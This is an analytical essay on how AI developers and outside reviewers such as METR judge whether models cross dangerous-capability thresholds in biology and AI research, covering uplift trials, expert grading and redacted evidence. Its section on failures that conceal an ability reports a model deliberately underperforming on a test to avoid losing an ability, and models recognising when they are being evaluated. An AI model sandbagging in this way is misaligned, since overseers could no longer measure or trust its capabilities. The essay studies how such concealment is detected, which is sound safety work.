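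Anthropic also ran an exercise closer to a portfolio. Ten biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defense each had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe with the model's help. Several outside experts graded each plan. Anthropic would have considered a single plan notable if it was credible, relied heavily on the model and clearly went beyond what earlier models had made possible. No plan qualified, and the best ones still had technical gaps. If each participant counts as one independent attempt, ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Because all ten used the model, the graders had to judge how much it had contributed.

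Later system cards show that these judgments have become harder. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. The next version, Mythos 5.1, scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic noted that this evaluation appeared saturated and used simulated influence campaigns. A high score on an easy simulation may not mean that a model could manipulate real people, so saturation can cause false alarms as well as hide danger.

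### Trials of how much a model helps

An expert can judge whether a plan is sound, but usually can't tell what the person who wrote it would have managed without AI. A controlled study compares people who use a model with similar people who use only the internet. The difference in performance between the groups is called uplift. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't.

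Anthropic's card reports one such comparison. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult published procedure. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group using Mythos Preview had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

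| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People using Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |
| People using Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People using Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |

People using Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a group of six who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best one had two critical failures. The model's help was not enough to meet the standard Anthropic had set.

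Smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret. The group using Opus 4.5 did better than the group using the newer Opus 4.6, but it had four days instead of three to use its 16 hours. With ten people in each group, the gap could also be due to luck. The agent working alone did about as well as the biologists using the same model, so the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do.

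These participants also knew much more biology than the people CB-1 is about, who might have only an undergraduate science degree. Two larger studies tested novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave people without specialist training written and computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Those using language models were about four times as accurate as those using only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

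Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a preregistered randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of practical laboratory tasks. Of the people with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The group with models had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

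The contrast may arise because laboratory work depends on manual skill and practice as well as written knowledge. But the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a large benefit from the models. With roughly 76 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference in completion rates is about 7.5 percentage points, so the models could have nearly doubled the rate without the trial detecting it. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10%.

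The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. A trial that takes months is better suited to measuring how a type of assistance affects people than to deciding whether to release a particular new model.

### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

The automated R&D threshold is even harder to test, because it concerns the pace of a whole company's research, which no single task can measure. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on the experience of staff who had used the model extensively in their daily work. To them, the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones.

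In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months' work on its scaffold. Anthropic didn't discuss the answers with the respondents, but suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers, as it had for the previous model. Following up on only the alarming answers would bias such a survey toward lower estimates, because people who had underestimated the model wouldn't be asked to reconsider.

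Staff can also overestimate how much a model helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* challenges reports of a fourfold gain in productivity and offers a rough guess that Mythos had sped up the staff's work by a factor of about 1.55. Anthropic points out that doubling each person's output would speed up AI progress by much less than a factor of two, partly because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

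METR (2026) had already criticized this kind of evidence in its outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

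What Anthropic published then differed from what it told METR. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was only slightly below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

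METR published this review alongside a much larger investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

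METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main calculation used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
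| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

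The threshold, as Anthropic explained it in April, concerns only the acceleration that AI itself causes, because hiring more people or buying more computers also speeds up research. METR's tentative estimate was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Applied to the main estimate, that gives a rough figure for AI's effect alone:

1 + 0.80 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This is below 2, but the upper end of METR's interval gives about 2.4, so the evidence doesn't settle which side of the line Anthropic was on. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the same findings as showing that the company had already crossed it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

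Readers can't fully check either interpretation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to report that there were cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so publishing everything might not have ended the disagreement.

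The investigation partly resembled a portfolio evaluation, because a small team with wide access studied records of real work and formed an overall judgment. But much of the evidence still came from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that this evidence may not apply to more complicated work. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

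In April, Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to give an early warning, before AI-driven research became extremely fast. A company with that aim has reason to act while the evidence is still unclear, since waiting for a precise measurement could mean acting too late.

### Grades that outsiders cannot check

A skeptical engineer can download ordinary software and try it, but nobody should publish a promising plan for a weapon so that outsiders can check the experts' grading. Even the experts' detailed objections may be hazardous to publish, because readers could use them to fix the plan.

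Few people are qualified to do the grading, and some of them already work for or advise the developer, so it is hard to find a second panel that is both expert and independent. In the exercise with the ten biologists, several outside experts graded every plan, which was better than the single grader per paper in the shadow evaluation. Anthropic described the experts' overall conclusions but not how closely their scores agreed. Agreement figures contain no dangerous information, so developers could publish them, along with the number of graders, the distribution of scores and the date they set the passing standard.

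Independent experts with suitable security arrangements could also regrade a random sample. Auditors in Kentucky found overgenerous grading without publishing students' portfolios. An auditor of dangerous work could likewise publish only how much higher or lower the new grades were. The auditor could add plans with known errors to check that graders notice serious faults, though someone would have to prepare these plans and keep them secure too.

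Another option is to test a harmless job that requires similar skills. Anyone can inspect the results, but these are weaker evidence about the dangerous job. Anthropic did something like this for biological design, using an unpublished problem from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Dyno had already given the problem to 57 human specialists. Mythos Preview's average performance was in the top quarter of the human results but below the best person's. A computer scored the work, so no expert had to judge it. Anthropic regards success on this problem as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences, and it is unclear what the result implies about longer jobs.

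Commercial secrecy needs a different solution. Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts to METR's assessment was that the information could help competitors, not that it would help someone build a weapon. A regulator or another body that doesn't develop AI could examine such evidence without giving rivals an advantage. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to obtain the full report by subpoena. More people could then review the evidence, although legislators would still need technical advisers to interpret it.

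Developers also have a stake in the grade, as Kentucky's teachers did. A company can avoid costs and delay if it concludes that its model is below a threshold, though it may also benefit from making its models seem powerful. In both of its reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, so its complaints are mainly about how well the evidence supported the company's judgments. METR's *Updates* lists several other outside checks in 2026, including evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release.

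### Failures that conceal an ability

The success rates calculated from a run of failures are valid only if the attempts were independent and the model had a fair chance each time. A poor scaffold, a small budget or a model that is trying to fail can affect every attempt in the same way.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance, and it can determine whether a model appears to cross a threshold. In one of Anthropic's R&D tests, the model has to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic judged a 200-fold speedup equal to eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup equal to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup in the standard scaffold, below the eight-hour threshold, and a 427-fold speedup in an experimental scaffold, above the 40-hour threshold.

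Simple mistakes can have a similar effect. Anthropic found that a fault in its testing software had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context even when they could handle a million. It retested Opus 4.6, and the new scores did not change its conclusions about risk. Anthropic also guards against weak elicitation by testing versions of a model that don't refuse harmful requests and reporting the highest score from several versions on each automated test.

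Extra effort by evaluators may not reveal a capability if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave several models arithmetic problems and told them in an accompanying document that high scores would lead to the removal of their arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse than it could have. The test shows that a model can lower its score when it has a reason to, but it was artificial and doesn't show that current models hide dangerous abilities.

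A model can sandbag (deliberately underperform) selectively only if it recognizes when it is being tested. METR's *Notes* describes a November 2026 study of 55 evaluations, 36 of capability and 19 of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Such a model could sandbag on capability tests while still behaving well on alignment tests.

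Kapoor and colleagues argue that when a model succeeds, it matters little whether it detected the test. The model may have performed better than it would in ordinary use, but an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities wants to see its best performance.

The argument doesn't cover failures. A model that recognizes a test and fails may be unable to do the task or unwilling to show that it can. Repeating the test doesn't solve this. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and a model with that ability normally succeeds 60% of the time. After five failures, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 1%:

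0.4⁵ ÷ (0.4⁵ + 1) ≈ 0.01

If there is a 10% chance that a capable model would deliberately fail every time, then after the same five failures, the chance that the model has the ability is about 10%. More failures can't bring it below 9%, because they don't rule out a capable model that always fails deliberately. The same calculation applies if there is a 10% chance that the scaffold makes the task impossible.

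Evaluators can look for sandbagging in a model's logs or internal activity, or train the model to perform better. Jordan Taylor and colleagues tested these methods in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Training on a single correct example consistently restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

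That ambiguity matters less for a threshold decision, because a model that becomes dangerous after one example probably needs safeguards either way. But the method requires a correct example, which may be hard to produce and unsafe to keep if the task is dangerous. Researchers also built these sandbagging models themselves, and a model that learned to hide its abilities in another way might be harder to correct.

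### Matching the evidence to the claim

Disputes about dangerous abilities often arise because people use one kind of evidence to support several claims. A polished protocol may show that an agent can write protocols, but not that a novice could follow one. A benchmark can show that a new model beats its predecessor, but not whether either could complete a long project.

| Claim | Most suitable evidence | What could make it wrong |
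|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a skill the dangerous job requires | Low benchmark scores despite strong elicitation | Sandbagging, or another way to do the job |
| The model can do a particular long job | One success in a portfolio evaluation, with a full log | Cheating, copied work or unrecorded human help |
| The model is more capable than an earlier one | A benchmark with the same tasks and conditions | Saturation or training aimed at the test |
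| The model helps people do a job | A controlled study | Too few participants, or people and tasks unlike the real ones |
| The model cannot do the job at all | Several kinds of evidence together | A shared weakness, such as poor elicitation |

Low benchmark scores were once the easiest evidence to get for the claim in the first row. As models pass those benchmarks, developers need portfolios and controlled studies more, but neither can replace that evidence. A portfolio contains too few attempts to rule much out, and a controlled study usually ends too late to inform a release decision. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

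Combining methods helps most when their errors are unrelated. Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 in April rested on the expert panel, the ten biologists' plans and the design problem. Of these, only the design problem did not depend on experts' judgment. If the experts were too lenient, a second panel trained in the same field might make the same mistake. If the evaluators used the wrong version of the model, all three results could be wrong.

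### How much weight to give expert judgment

Anthropic treats expert judgment as unavoidable. It acknowledges that its decisions involve "judgment calls" and has moved away from treating individual tests as proof that a model is or isn't dangerous. Experts can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, such as a model's habit of elaborating on unworkable ideas. But when a decision depends on an overall impression, it is harder for outsiders to say what evidence would have changed it.

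METR accepts the use of judgment but wants better evidence to support it. In its review of the February report, it recommended larger staff surveys, neutral wording, more detailed answer options and more evidence that could give early warning of danger. These changes would make surveys more informative, but the respondents would still work for a company that benefits from the answer.

Judgments of this kind can also be badly wrong in either direction. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which is lower than most of METR's estimates. The fourfold productivity gain that Redwood Research disputed would have been an overestimate. Experts are more reliable when they identify a specific fault that another expert can confirm than when they estimate how close a model is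 to a threshold.

A stricter position is that a developer must apply safeguards unless it can show that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic took a similar approach for CB-1. This position makes the most sense when safeguards cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. If that harm is 20 times the cost, and the safeguards would reliably prevent it, they are worth having whenever the chance that they are needed exceeds 5%. None of the small evaluations described here could lower that chance below 5% by itself.

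The downside of this approach depends on the safeguard. Filters that block some biology questions inconvenience legitimate scientists, though Anthropic lets some users apply for exemptions. Stopping the development or release of a model is far more expensive, and a developer would want stronger evidence before doing so. A threshold can therefore have stages, requiring filters when experts can't rule out a danger and harsher restrictions when a documented success or a controlled study shows that the danger is real.
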